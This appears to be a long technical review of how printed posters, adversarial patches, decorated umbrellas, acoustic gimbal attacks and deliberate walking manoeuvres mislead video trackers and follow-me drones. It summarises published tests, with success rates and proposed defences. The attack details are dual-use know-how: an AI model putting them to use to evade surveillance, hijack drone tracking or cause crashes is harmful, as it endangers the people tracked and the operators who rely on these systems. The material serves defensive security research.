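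With a weight of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the running average changes more slowly, so the old appearance still makes up half of it after 68 wrong matches, or 2.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. That should be long enough for most people to walk past a poster. The FairMOT test on false boxes also supports slower updating, since faster updating made that tracker much easier to mislead. But the average would also need 2.3 seconds to adapt to someone who turned their back to the camera. If the person disappeared behind something in that time, the tracker might not recognise them afterwards. A slower average also doesn't help if the tracker never compares the person with it, for example because they reappear too far from the predicted position.

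DeepSORT could use a typical distance from the stored vectors rather than the smallest. With 99 vectors of the person and one of the poster, the median distance from the poster would still be about 0.6, so a single wrong match would have little influence. But it would also reject someone who had faced the camera for 90 frames and then turned round, even if the other ten vectors showed their back.

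### Checking again later

A tracker could also look for captures after they happen. When a new track starts close to an existing one, the tracker could compare the new track's appearance vectors with the oldest vectors in the existing track. If new track 12 looks like track 7 did three seconds ago, and track 7 now looks different and has stopped moving, the tracker could give the number 7 back to the person.

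DeepSORT already stores enough of a track's earlier appearance for this comparison if the check comes within about 100 frames. BoT-SORT would need to save separate copies, because after 22 wrong matches the earlier appearance makes up only 10% of its running average. Both would need a new rule for comparing active tracks, and that rule could introduce new mistakes. For example, it might swap the ID numbers of two people in the same uniform when one stops and the other walks out from behind that person.

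For recorded video, a delay of several seconds hardly matters. Aharon and colleagues note that offline methods, which process the whole recording afterwards, can improve results significantly. But methods that join the end of one track to the start of a later one would still miss a capture, since the track on the poster may continue long after the person's new track begins. Delay matters more for a follow-me drone, because if it has stopped at the poster, the person may be out of view before the tracker has collected enough evidence to correct the number.

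## Printed pictures in front of real cameras: posters, patches and drones

Researchers have made a drone's tracker switch from the person it was following to a poster. However, the poster was not an ordinary photograph, and the tracker followed only one target.

In experiments with real cameras, most of the pictures that researchers print or show on a screen are adversarial examples, meaning they are optimised to mislead a neural network. They can affect the network far more strongly than pictures not designed for this purpose.

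Three studies come closest to testing a poster beside a walkway. *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2019) displayed posters on a television while people walked past. *PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) printed patches on boards and tested them on multi-object trackers. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) put pictures on umbrellas to mislead drones that follow people.

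| Test | Picture | Position | Tracker follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiyatno and Xu | optimised poster | fixed | one target |
| Long and colleagues, main tests | optimised patch | on the target | many targets |
| Long and colleagues, one demonstration | optimised patch | fixed | many targets |
| Long and colleagues, control | ordinary image, 50 cm square | partly covering the target | many targets |
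| Xie and colleagues, baseline | photograph of a person, added digitally | on the target's umbrella | one target |
| Xie and colleagues, main tests | optimised pattern | on the target's umbrella | one target |

None of these tests combines an ordinary life-size photograph in a fixed place with a tracker that follows many people.

### A poster that captures a single-object tracker

Wiyatno and Xu attacked GOTURN, a single-object tracker with no person detector and no step that matches boxes to tracks. GOTURN crops the same region from the previous and current frames, an area around the target's last box with twice its width and height. A neural network compares the two crops and returns the target's new box.

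The size of this region limits how far away the tracker can find the person again. Suppose the tracker's box is 60 pixels wide and stays on a poster while the person walks away at 4 pixels per frame. The region extends 60 pixels to each side of the box's centre, so the person is completely outside it after 23 frames. Even if the poster then disappears, the tracker cannot return to the person unless the person or the camera moves back.

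SORT has a similar problem after a capture, when the person is too far from the track's predicted box to match it. Each tracker's last output determines where it searches next, so one error makes another more likely. Identity capture can therefore happen without a separate detector or association step.

Wiyatno and Xu optimised their posters in a simulator, with full access to the network's weights. They measured the effect by running the tracker twice on each simulated scene, once with the optimised poster and once with the picture it started from. For each run, they averaged the IoU between the tracker's box and the person's true box. The score is the difference between the two averages:

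score = average IoU with the starting picture − average IoU with the optimised poster

At scores around 0.2, the box grew and became less accurate while the person was in front of the poster, but the tracker recovered afterwards. Above 0.4, the tracker consistently lost the person. Two of the posters in the paper scored 0.50 and 0.53.

Subtracting the first run isolates the effect of the optimisation, but it also removes any effect of the starting picture, so the score would not show whether an ordinary picture already confused the tracker. Even without the subtraction, the results would provide little evidence about photographs of people, because most of the starting pictures were random patterns.

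Some posters imitated recognisable pictures. One altered picture of waves scored −0.01, so it was no more disruptive than the original. A version with larger changes scored 0.42. Posters based on pictures of dogs and of a robot scored about 0.3. The pattern that the program added therefore caused the measured effect.

To test the posters with a real camera, Wiyatno and Xu showed them on a 50-inch television indoors and filmed people with a small drone. When the drone was stationary, the tracker locked strongly onto the poster in 57 of 80 runs (71%). When the drone used the tracker's output to follow the person, this happened in only 6 of 18 runs (33%).

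In the stationary runs, only posters with dark striped patches consistently held the tracker. A person could regain the tracker by completely covering the patch, but it returned to the patch as soon as they moved away. The track in the DeepSORT example could return to the poster in the same way, but GOTURN stores no appearance vectors that a poster could contaminate.

A moving drone was harder to mislead partly because its momentum often brought the tracker back to the person. A drone that keeps moving with the person keeps them near the same place in the image while the poster slides out of view. Wiyatno and Xu also blame motion blur, uneven light and reflections, which their simulator did not reproduce.

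The test conditions favoured the attack. Before each test, the researchers measured how the camera reproduced colours under the current lighting and corrected its frames to match. In the simulator, the attack failed when the poster was half its usual size of 2.6 by 2 metres.

Wiyatno and Xu suggest that the stripes may have looked to the tracker like the simulated people and robots it was partly trained on. If so, the posters worked partly as crude pictures of a target, although people would not recognise one in them. Wiyatno and Xu did not test this by showing the tracker an ordinary picture of a person.

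### What the PapMOT patch has to do

To mislead a multi-object tracker, a patch needs its own box, which must fit the person's track well enough that the tracker might assign it the person's identity. Long and colleagues therefore trained their patches to do several things at once.

The training rewards a false box that overlaps the person's box as much as possible, because a tracker matching boxes would give a false box far from the person its own identity number. It also rewards a smaller box and a lower detection score for the person. A final term favours smooth colour changes, which make the patch easier to print.

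In the digital tests, the program pasted patches into existing videos and attacked half of the boxes. The table gives two measures for MOT17. The first is the number of identity switches as a percentage of the maximum that Long and colleagues consider possible, which is the number of frames in the video divided by the number of consecutive frames under attack. The second is the average fall in MOTA and IDF1, divided by the share of boxes under attack.

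| Attack | ByteTrack, switches | ByteTrack, loss of accuracy | FairMOT, switches | FairMOT, loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier patch aimed at the detector | 7.4 | 61.4 | 6.2 | 61.3 |
| Digital hijacking | 25.4 | 8.4 | 26.5 | 10.0 |
| PapMOT | 79.5 | 94.6 | 46.2 | 76.8 |
| PapMOT without the box term | 7.2 | 61.3 | 5.6 | 50.5 |
| PapMOT without the score term | 52.6 | 21.9 | 29.3 | 11.0 |

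The patches attacked half of the boxes, so a figure of 94.6 means that ByteTrack's two accuracy scores fell by about 47 points on average.

The last two rows are the most useful for understanding posters. The box term covers both the overlap and the size of the boxes. Without it, the patch still badly damaged detection but caused few identity switches. This agrees with the position and size limits worked out for SORT.

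Without the score term, the training no longer lowered the person's detection score directly, but the patch still caused about two thirds as many switches in both trackers as it did with the term. This version is closer to an ordinary photograph, which can't be trained to lower anyone's score. It still has a large advantage over a photograph, because the program shaped its false box to match the person's and the patch moved with them. When the two boxes overlap heavily, duplicate removal may also delete the person's box, which creates the missing detection that the attack relies on.

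FairMOT compares appearance as well as position, and on MOT17 it had far fewer switches than ByteTrack. But the difference nearly disappeared on other videos. On MOT20, the switch measure was 56.6 for FairMOT and 53.9 for ByteTrack. The results therefore don't show that comparing appearance reliably protects identities from these patches.

The MOT17 figures may also be too high for unfamiliar scenes, because the training used MOT17 images. Long and colleagues attribute much of the success on MOT17 to this. Against ByteTrack, the switch measure fell from 79.5 on MOT17 to 53.9 on MOT20.

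None of these figures measures how often an identity number ended up on a patch and stayed there. Such a capture would also differ from a capture by a poster, because a number on a chest patch keeps moving with the wearer, whereas a number on a poster stays in place.

### A patch on a stand and an ordinary image

For the physical tests, Long and colleagues printed the patches on foam boards 50 centimetres square. They had trained the patches against FairMOT but tested them on ByteTrack's detector, which is a different network.

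When a pedestrian wore a patch, the detector returned an extra box and the pedestrian's identity number changed within 30 frames. In another test, someone wearing a patch walked in front of a second person. The tracker gave the wearer two identity numbers, one of which switched, and both people's boxes became less accurate.

The demonstration closest to a cardboard figure used a stationary patch, which the tracker misidentified as a pedestrian. When a real pedestrian walked behind the patch, that person's ID number immediately changed from 2 to 1.

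This was an identity switch beside a static decoy in a multi-object tracker, but it may not have been an identity capture. Long and colleagues do not say which object had number 1 before the switch or what happened to number 2. If number 1 had belonged to the patch, the person took its number. The patch may then have taken number 2, or that number may have disappeared.

Such an exchange seems unlikely under SORT's rules if the boxes are steady. But the box around an optimised patch can change size or position as the person behind it changes the surrounding pixels, and this could be enough to reverse the best assignment.

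There are no success rates for the physical demonstrations, and the patches worked only at short range, with effective distances from the camera of 0.8 to 4.1 metres across three patches. Patches generally had to face within about 15 degrees of the camera and worked better in relatively dark surroundings. A camera high on a building would usually be further away and look down at a steeper angle.

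Long and colleagues also tested an ordinary image, a white board and a black board, each the same size as the optimised patches. Each partly covered the person, but the person kept the same number throughout the video. They conclude that it is difficult to attack a multi-object tracker with an unoptimised patch.

That is good evidence that covering part of someone with a board isn't enough to change their number, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a life-size photograph. A person 1.6 metres tall is more than three times as tall as the board, so even a printed figure that had the person's proportions and filled the board's height would be too small to match the person's track in ByteTrack, as a figure printed on clothing would be.

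A box around the whole board could reach an IoU of about 0.29 with a person's box that is a third as wide as it is tall. ByteTrack could match the person's track to the board's box, but would still match it to the person's own box if the detector found it. An optimised patch can avoid this limit if the detector returns a box larger than the board. An ordinary photograph usually has to be large enough to produce a person-sized box.

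The control is also very small, with only one video for each kind of board. Even if a photograph captured a number in half of all passes, these videos could easily show no capture. Testing the broader conclusion would require a full-size print and many more passes.

### A photograph of a person on an umbrella

Of the three, only Xie and colleagues tested an ordinary photograph of a person as the decoy. They studied drones that follow one person, and they aimed to bring the drone closer rather than make it follow someone else.

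Such a drone often estimates distance from the size of the target's box. When the box shrinks, the drone flies closer until the box is back to its original size. If the drone is following someone 1.7 metres tall from 12 metres away and its tracker locks onto a printed figure half a metre tall, it will fly to within 12 × 0.5 / 1.7, or about 3.5 metres, of the figure. With a life-size figure, it would stay roughly 12 metres away.

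In the main attack, the person opened an umbrella with an optimised pattern towards the drone, hiding much of their body. As a simpler comparison, Xie and colleagues tried photographs of the people in their videos. Printing a photograph takes no knowledge of machine learning, and the photograph resembles the person the drone is following.

The photographs were rendered on umbrellas in recorded videos, not printed, and were tested at different sizes. The transformer-based MixFormer was easier to mislead with a smaller figure, while the three SiamRPN trackers were easier to mislead with a medium-sized one because they penalise large changes in box size. The comparison used the figure size that worked best overall.

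The score depends on the size and confidence of the tracker's box, as well as on whether the tracker left the person. A frame counts as a success only if the box is inside the umbrella, smaller than a set fraction of the umbrella's area, and above a set confidence score. Xie and colleagues average the success rate over limits from 0.1 to 0.9 for both area and confidence. A box that covers half the umbrella meets only five of the nine area limits, so it would score about 56% even if the tracker locked onto the umbrella in every frame with full confidence.

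| Tracker | Photograph | Simpler optimised umbrella | Full optimised umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 46.3% | 42.0% | 78.7% |
| SiamRPN with AlexNet | 37.2% | 17.0% | 35.6% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet | 24.9% | 44.3% | 50.8% |
| SiamRPN with MobileNet | 35.5% | 32.1% | 49.1% |
| Average | 36.0% | 33.9% | 53.6% |

Although the photograph was only a baseline, it had a higher average than the simpler optimised umbrella and beat it on three of the four trackers. It also slightly beat the full version on one of them. Xie and colleagues write that their attack consistently outperformed the photograph, but only the full version's averages support that.

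So a picture doesn't need an optimised pattern to draw a single-object tracker's box onto it. But the photograph had a large advantage over a poster beside a walkway, because the umbrella covered much of the real target. The comparison also didn't include a blank umbrella, so some of the 36% might come from the tracker settling on part of the umbrella rather than from the photograph.

Changing the scene had a large effect on the photograph's score.

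| Scene | Photograph | Full optimised umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Original people and places | 36.0% | 53.6% |
| New place | 27.3% | 61.8% |
| New person | 15.0% | 56.6% |
| New person and place | 12.6% | 34.0% |

A photograph probably works best when it shows the person the tracker is following. Xie and colleagues conclude that it may be useful only to an attacker who knows the person and the place in advance.

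But their description of the test leaves some doubt about what "new" means for the photographs. They used the same 16 photographs, covering four people at four places, in the first test and in the other scenes. For the six videos in the first test they count 96 combinations, which implies that they ran every photograph on every video, including photographs of other people. If so, the drop may partly reflect differences between the videos. But the videos were not simply harder for every attack, because the optimised umbrella did not have a similar drop when only the person or only the place changed.

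Even if resemblance explains the whole drop, a poster could still capture a passer-by's identity in SORT or ByteTrack, where the photograph can show a complete stranger.

### What happened with commercial drones

Xie and colleagues tested printed umbrellas on three commercial drones, with ten flights each and no access to the drones' tracking software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. The umbrella brought it within 9 metres in 60% of flights and within 6 metres in 30%, but never caused a crash. The umbrella led to a crash in 60% of flights with the DJI Neo and 80% with the HoverAir, two lighter drones that followed from about 2 metres.

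A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten repeated tests, so hiding the person was not enough to make the drones approach without the pattern. No drone was tested with an ordinary photograph on the umbrella, so there is no physical result to compare with the 36% from the digital test.

Only one of the optimised patterns worked on the commercial drones. It looked like a standing person and came from the simpler version of the attack on MixFormer. In digital tests on other trackers, this pattern had an average score of 18.2%, the highest of all the patterns. Patterns from the simpler version of the attack averaged 13.1% on trackers they were not made for, compared with 4.0% for those from the full version.

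This is some evidence that a human shape can mislead several trackers, even when the program optimising the pattern has no access to them. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary photograph could do the same, because the successful pattern still came from optimisation. Xie and colleagues suggest it may also have worked because patterns made against transformer networks such as MixFormer often transfer better to other networks than patterns made against the older convolutional networks in SiamRPN.

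### Drones led to another person

A drone can also switch from its target to another real object. Li, Brewington and colleagues (2025), in *Hijacking Attacks on UAV Follow-Me Systems in Realistic Scenarios*, used existing attacks on trackers to make a follow-me drone track the wrong subject. They raised the success rate from 47% to 95% by exploiting inaccurate sensor measurements and an unstable camera mount. The camera's movement can therefore matter as much as the picture that reaches the tracker.

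The group then studied camera movement more directly. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) describes their next attack, which uses sound to disturb the motorised mount that steadies a drone's camera. The camera's view shifts, and the tracker may switch to a second person or vehicle the attacker has chosen. This decoy is real and usually moving, so the experiment tests how a tracker changes targets, not whether it mistakes a picture for a person.

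In simulation, the tracker switched to the chosen object in 75.0% of trials and lost both objects in another 18.6%. *Target Switch Attacks on Gimbal-Stabilized Visual Tracking Systems via Acoustic Injection*, a shorter account of the same project by Li, Brewington and colleagues, reports a higher switch rate of 80.6%. In the full paper's physical tests, most of which kept the drone on a stand, the rate was 79.1%. In flight, a commercial drone's own tracker switched in 60% of trials and either switched or lost its target in 80%.

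The simulations included two multi-object trackers, SORT and UCMCTrack, the second of which corrects for camera movement. Averaged over two camera mounts, SORT switched in 57% of trials and UCMCTrack in 65%. Of two single-object trackers that compare appearance, SiamRPN switched in 87% and DaSiamRPN in 95%.

Li and colleagues conclude that comparing appearance does not make trackers more resistant to this attack. They suggest that it can help the tracker switch to the second person instead of losing both people in the background. However, the trackers also search differently. SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN look for one target in a limited region, while SORT can give a person a new number if nothing fits the old track. The test included no multi-object tracker that compares appearance, such as DeepSORT or BoT-SORT, so it cannot separate the effect of comparing appearance from the effect of the search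 method.

SORT also switched in 11.1% of trials without any attack. In simulated wind, it never made a lasting switch to the other object, but it lost the target in 75% of trials, so ordinary camera movement can cause tracking failures too.

A sudden camera movement could in principle help a poster capture an identity even when the detector finds everyone. Suppose a person stands 60 pixels to the right of a life-size poster, SORT has an established track for each, and both boxes are 60 pixels wide. The camera then turns so that everything in the image moves 60 pixels to the right between two frames.

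The poster's box is now exactly where SORT predicted the person's box. The person's box no longer overlaps either prediction, and the poster's box no longer overlaps the prediction from its own track. SORT therefore matches the person's track to the poster and gives the person a new number. If the camera immediately turns back, both original tracks fit again and the person gets the old number back, but if it stays in its new position, the old number stays on the poster.

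A camera movement can therefore cause a capture even when no detection is missed and the poster has its own track. But the movement must have about the right size and direction, so this calculation doesn't show how often wind or a sharp turn would cause a capture.

### Testing an ordinary photograph

Wang and colleagues point out that the real-world impact of attacks on single-object trackers is unclear, because most surveillance and self-driving systems follow many objects. The physical tests of multi-object trackers don't resolve this, because Ma and colleagues used optimised patches on a car, and PapMOT used patches too small to stand in for a life-size photograph.

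Researchers could directly test whether a printed picture captures a tracked person's identity by placing a life-size photograph of a person on a free-standing board, having people walk behind it, and running several trackers on the recordings. They should then repeat the walks with a blank board of the same size. Both boards would hide the walker for the same time, but only the photograph should be detected as a person. If walkers lost their ID numbers equally often behind both boards, the cause would be the occlusion.

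Li and colleagues count a switch only if the tracker's box contains the centre of the wrong object for at least ten consecutive frames and stays with that object until the end of the trial. If the wrong object were a photograph, this rule would identify captures better than counting every identity switch, because it would count lasting captures and leave out brief errors.

The researchers should also record the detector's boxes before the tracker uses them. If the detector never found the photograph, an absence of captures would not be evidence about the tracker's rules. If it found both the photograph and the walker in every frame, the test would lack the interrupted detections that make capture likely in SORT. Moving the same photograph to a wall would show how much capture depends on whether the person walks behind the photograph or in front of it.

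If a capture happened in 1% of independent passes, such a test would need about 300 passes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one capture. A busy walkway could produce that many passes in a day, so even a 1% rate could matter for a camera that is always on.

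## Motion checks, and an identity transferred by walking alone

A tracker that checks movement to tell a person from a poster has to allow for people stopping, turning round and standing still.

### A limit on the jump

DeepSORT's motion gate compares the gap between a track's predicted box and a detected box with the error that the filter expects. It uses the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (d − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (d − y)

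Here d contains four measurements of the detected box: the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, its width-to-height ratio and its height. The predicted values are in y, and the matrix S describes the uncertainty in the differences between d and y. If the four uncertainties are independent, D² is the sum of four terms, each of the form (difference / standard deviation)². A gap of 20 pixels therefore adds much more to D² when the uncertainty in the filter's position estimate is small than when it is large.

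Wojke and colleagues reject a match if D² is above 9.4877. If the filter's assumptions hold, 95% of correct matches are below this limit.

The DeepSORT code makes the uncertainty proportional to the box's height. The listing in Tencent Cloud's *【项目实践】从零开始学习Deep SORT+YOLO V3进行多目标跟踪(附注释项目代码)* gives a factor of 1/20 for position, and Proginn's *目标跟踪初探之DeepSORT* shows the filter multiplying this factor by the height at each prediction. For a box 180 pixels tall, the position uncertainty is 9 pixels.

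In frame 1 of the SORT example, the poster's box was 8 pixels from the person's predicted box. With a standard deviation of 9 pixels, D² is (8/9)², or 0.79. The actual uncertainty is larger because it includes detection noise and the uncertainty left over from earlier frames. If the detection noise is also 9 pixels, the standard deviation settles at about 15.5 pixels for a track matched in every frame, and D² falls to 0.27. In both cases, the poster is far inside the gate.

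Once the uncertainty has settled, the gate accepts a box of the right size up to 48 pixels to the side, compared with 32 pixels for SORT, but it is stricter about size. If the boxes have the same shape and centre, the figure on the poster must be between about 132 and 228 pixels tall, whereas SORT's overlap rule allows about 99 to 329. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmtrack.models.motion.kalman_filter* has an option that checks only the centre of the box, with a limit of 5.9915. This option reduces the sideways distance to about 38 pixels but accepts figures of any size.

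The gate widens while a track has no match. After nine missed frames, it extends about 156 pixels to each side, so the track could be matched to a picture more than two box widths from the person's predicted position. DeepSORT would still apply its appearance limit to such a match, but a tracker that used only the gate would have no other check to prevent it.

Wojke and colleagues also point out that when two tracks compete for one box, the Mahalanobis distance favours the more uncertain track. A box 10 pixels from the prediction of a settled track has a D² of 0.42, while a box 20 pixels from the prediction of a track that has gone unmatched for nine frames has a D² of 0.16. DeepSORT considers recently matched tracks first to avoid this.

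In *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024), a vehicle tracker that used this distance to choose its matches often assigned false detections to active tracks when the real object had no detection. A poster captures an identity in the same way. The tracker's HOTA score for cars was 30.8, compared with 38.3 for a distance based on the likelihood of each match. The data came from radar, which is noisier than lidar, so the size of the difference may not carry over to cameras.

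A tighter gate could reject the poster, but it would also reject people. To exclude the 8-pixel jump with the settled uncertainty, the limit on D² would have to be below 0.27, which would reject more than 99% of correct matches under the filter's own assumptions. Those assumptions allow for more error than a steady detector makes, so a limit in pixels might do less harm. With the simplified gains from the SORT example, someone who walks at 4 pixels per frame and stops dead is at most about 6 pixels from their predicted position, and someone who abruptly turns back is up to 12 pixels from it. A limit of 7 pixels would keep the match after the stop but lose it after the turn. At 10 frames per second instead of 30, even the stop produces a gap of more than 17 pixels.

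The gate also limits how long after a capture the track can still return to the person. In the SORT example, the person would walk out of range around frame 16.

### Does the track move like a person?

A tracker could instead check whether the whole track fits the kind of object the detector reports. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduces PercepGuard, a defence for self-driving cars that makes this check. It is meant to catch attacks that make a detector mistake one kind of object for another, such as a car for a person.

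PercepGuard gives the position, width and height of each box in a track to a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from frame to frame. The network predicts the object's class from these values alone. If it predicts a car and the detector reports a person, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

On real driving videos without attacks, PercepGuard's false alarm rate was 5%. It detected over 99% of attacks by attackers unaware of it, but only 86% when the attacker also tried to evade it with the largest patches. In simulation, adding the camera car's speed and the object's relative velocity raised this to 99%, because a pedestrian is unlikely to keep pace with a fast car. The network needed about five frames to decide. Man and colleagues equate this with 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second, but their driving videos had only five frames per second, so the boxes the network learned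 from covered about a second.

They also tested ordinary photographs of people, which they displayed on a 40-inch screen on the back of a truck or projected onto the vehicle, and filmed from a car behind. YOLOv3 detected the photograph as a person in at least three consecutive frames in 63% of tests with the screen and 59% with the projector. This shows that an unoptimised photograph can fool a detector on a real road or in a garage, but results from a small picture on a truck don't reliably predict how well a life-size poster on a wall would work.

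PercepGuard detected 83% of the successful photographs on the screen and all of the projected ones. In the two cases it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, which is also a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

A poster never moves, but pedestrians also stand still. In a fixed camera's image, the poster's track is a tall, narrow box that stays in one place, like the track of someone waiting. In the image from a camera on a car, a roadside poster moves just as a person standing on the pavement does. Knowing the car's speed does not help tell them apart, because both are stationary on the ground. The track also has the class "person" before and after the capture, and slowing to a stop is consistent with that class.

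Man and colleagues suggested that PercepGuard might also detect tracker hijacking, because a displaced box may move implausibly. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) later tested this in *VOGUES* by moving vehicles' tracks 200 pixels sideways to imitate a lane change, and PercepGuard detected none of these attacks.

Xie and colleagues tested PercepGuard on their umbrellas, which draw a drone's tracker away from the person it is following. It raised an alarm for 61% of the original attacks, but for only 3% after they optimised the umbrella's pattern so that the boxes behaved like a pedestrian's. A poster would not need this optimisation, because its box already behaves like that of a person standing still.

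### Matching people to their body parts

*VOGUES* checks tracked objects against detected body parts. A pose estimator, a neural network that locates joints and other points on a body, searches the image separately from the tracker. The program draws a box around each set of body parts and tries to pair it with a tracked object, requiring an IoU of at least 0.5. It raises an alarm if any object or set of parts remains unpaired. A second network checks whether the parts move plausibly over time.

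With real cameras, this method detected all hijacking attacks on pedestrians and 91% of those on vehicles, because the hijacked box was in one place while the victim's body parts were still in another. But a life-size photograph also has a head, arms and legs in the right places. Muller and colleagues say their method cannot detect attacks that create a false object, because such objects can look realistic even to people.

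However, this check might detect the moment of capture. Muller and colleagues describe an attacker who hijacks a pedestrian's track and projects a picture of another pedestrian at the track's new position. The picture supplies the missing body parts, but the real pedestrian's parts are left without a track, which triggers an alarm. The same alarm could occur beside a poster if the detector missed a visible person but the pose estimator found them. If a cardboard figure hid the person, both networks would probably miss them. Once the person had a new track, every box would again have a body, and the check would not raise an alarm.

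A poster might also cause false alarms. If the detector found it in only some frames but the pose estimator found it in all of them, its body parts would repeatedly have no matching object. Muller and colleagues measured a 3% false alarm rate for surveillance, but on single images. At that rate, a camera recording 30 images per second could average almost one false alarm per second if the errors were independent. In practice, errors would probably come in groups, and an operator could require several alarms in a row.

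Hidden body parts are a greater problem. When Xie and colleagues adapted the method to drone tracking, it raised an alarm for 4% of normal inputs but 66% of those with an ordinary umbrella, more than the 52% for their adapted attack. They had to train their own version of the network that checks movement, so the original might do somewhat better. But people beside cardboard figures and advertising panels are often partly hidden too, so the check may also raise alarms for them.

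The check on movement suggests another test, which Muller and colleagues did not try with photographs. A living person shifts their weight, turns their head and moves their arms, while the pose in a photograph never changes, so a tracker could flag a body that stays frozen for several seconds. The test would need a fairly close view. If someone 1.7 metres tall fills 180 pixels, a sway of one centimetre moves them by only about one pixel, and the detector's box can shake more than that. The test would also flag people who sit or stand very still, and it could miss a poster that moves in the wind.

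### A track that stops as another starts

When a poster captures a track's identity, the old track stops at the poster, and a new track starts nearby and continues at the old track's former speed. A person stopping would explain only the first of these, so a tracker could look for both together. This rule is a proposal derived from the SORT example, and there seems to be no published test of it.

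The tracker would store each track's position and velocity for the last few seconds. When a track slowed sharply, it would work out where the person would be if they had kept walking:

expected position = position before slowing + velocity before slowing × frames since then

If a new track had started close to that position and was moving at a similar velocity, the tracker would give it the old number and assign a new one to the track on the poster.

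In the version of the SORT example where the detector missed the person in frame 6, the old track was at −12 in frame 0, with a velocity of 4. At that velocity, it would have reached −12 + 4 × 7 = 16 in frame 7, which is where the person's new track starts. By frame 12, the old track's velocity has fallen from 4 to 0.30, while the new track has moved 20 pixels in five frames, or 4 pixels per frame. The tracker could therefore correct the number about a sixth of a second after the new track began.

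People who really stop can produce the same pattern. Suppose two friends walk side by side and the nearer one hides the other from the camera. If the nearer friend stops and the other walks on into view, the rule would give the stopped friend's number to the one still walking. Unrelated people can also cause false alarms. If new tracks start near a particular spot at random, once every 20 seconds on average, about 5% of the people who stop there will have one start within the same second. Checking the new track's position and direction would exclude many of these.

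Combining the rule with the delayed appearance check proposed for DeepSORT could remove most of the remaining mistakes, because when a friend has really stopped, their track still looks like them. The combined check would fail mainly when people wore similar clothes or the poster showed someone who resembled the passer-by.

The motion check would also miss some captures. Someone who was standing beside the poster has no earlier walking speed to compare, and someone who changes direction behind a panel will not reappear where expected. If the detector never finds the person again, there is no new track. If a sudden camera movement shifts someone's number to a poster that was already being tracked, the old track does not slow down in the usual way.

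Existing checks on new tracks have a different purpose. The defence by Gu and colleagues monitors how many tracks a tracker starts and keeps, to prevent an attacker from overloading the tracker with false ones. It uses only counts and ratios, so it cannot detect whether a new track belongs to a person who has just lost their number. It also limits new tracks when the load is high, which could leave a captured person without a number.

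*Label Hijacking in Track Consensus-Based Distributed Multi-Target Tracking* (2026) shows that a system may accept a physically implausible path if no rule forbids it. The paper studies networks of sensors that match their tracks and agree on shared labels. A track could take another target's label by switching abruptly, which produced such a path. The distance measure used to match tracks between sensors did not prevent this.

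### Transferring an identity on foot

Wang and colleagues showed that a person can make a tracker assign their own identity number to someone nearby by walking in a certain way. Their attack, AdvTraj, requires no picture, altered image or false detection.

The attacker is a person, robot or vehicle that the tracker is already following. The attacker knows where the camera is and can see the target, who does not cooperate. The strongest attacker also knows how the tracker works and can calculate each step as the target moves. Wang and colleagues assume a detector that finds everyone accurately, so any change of identity number comes from how the tracker links boxes.

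Their attack exploits the fact that the Hungarian algorithm minimises the total cost of all matches. The numbers swap when:

cost(attacker's box, target's track) + cost(target's box, attacker's track) < cost(attacker's box, attacker's track) + cost(target's box, target's track)

The attacker therefore has to be near the target's predicted position while the target is near the attacker's predicted position. In each frame, the program calculates a small movement that brings the attacker closer to meeting both conditions without exceeding a realistic walking speed.

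For example, suppose all boxes are 60 pixels wide and at the same height. The target's predicted position is 0, but they walked slightly faster than expected and are at 3. The attacker approached quickly from behind, so their predicted position is 6, but they slowed down and are at −6.

| | Attacker's box (at −6) | Target's box (at 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's track (predicted at 6) | IoU 0.67 | IoU 0.90 |
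| Target's track (predicted at 0) | IoU 0.82 | IoU 0.90 |

Keeping the numbers gives a total IoU of 1.57, and swapping them gives 1.72, so SORT swaps them. Without the 3-pixel error in the target's track, the target would have been exactly at the predicted position of 0, and keeping the numbers would have given the higher total, 1.67 to 1.64.

Wang and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each of three camera views, at 10 frames per second, with the attacker and target dressed identically. They calculated the movements for SORT and then replayed them on five other trackers. The table shows how often the two ID numbers swapped and stayed swapped.

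| Tracker | Camera high on a building | Car, people crossing in front | Car, people walking alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ByteTrack | 89% | 45% | 66% |
| OC-SORT | 92% | 69% | 69% |
| Deep OC-SORT | 93% | 74% | 80% |
| BoT-SORT | 74% | 78% | 79% |
| StrongSORT | 84% | 77% | 85% |

When people crossed paths without an attack, the rates were between 0% and 16%. Deep OC-SORT, BoT-SORT and StrongSORT compare appearance, but this gave them no clear advantage, since both people looked the same.

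A person cannot calculate exact steps while walking, so Wang and colleagues derived two simpler manoeuvres. An attacker who starts behind the target approaches quickly, then slows abruptly. An attacker who starts ahead waits for the target to pass, then speeds up in the same direction. Volunteers from the research team tried both in front of real cameras, with no knowledge of the tracker. Each cell in the next table gives two success rates, the first for similar clothes and the second for distinct clothes.

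| Tracker | Camera on a rooftop | Car, people crossing in front | Car, people walking alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 30% / 32.5% | 37.5% / 37.5% | 30% / 25% |
| ByteTrack | 40% / 30% | 37.5% / 32.5% | 20% / 20% |
| OC-SORT | 27.5% / 32.5% | 35% / 40% | 40% / 30% |
| Deep OC-SORT | 45% / 22.5% | 30% / 32.5% | 45% / 20% |
| BoT-SORT | 6.5% / 5% | 37.5% / 17.5% | 20% / 0% |
| StrongSORT | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 15% / 0% |

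These rates are lower than in the simulations, even though success was defined more loosely, as either person's number ending up on the other. Without the manoeuvres, the rates were between 0% and 20%. The highest rate with the manoeuvres was 45%, compared with 14% for ordinary crossings seen from the rooftop and 20% for people walking alongside the car.

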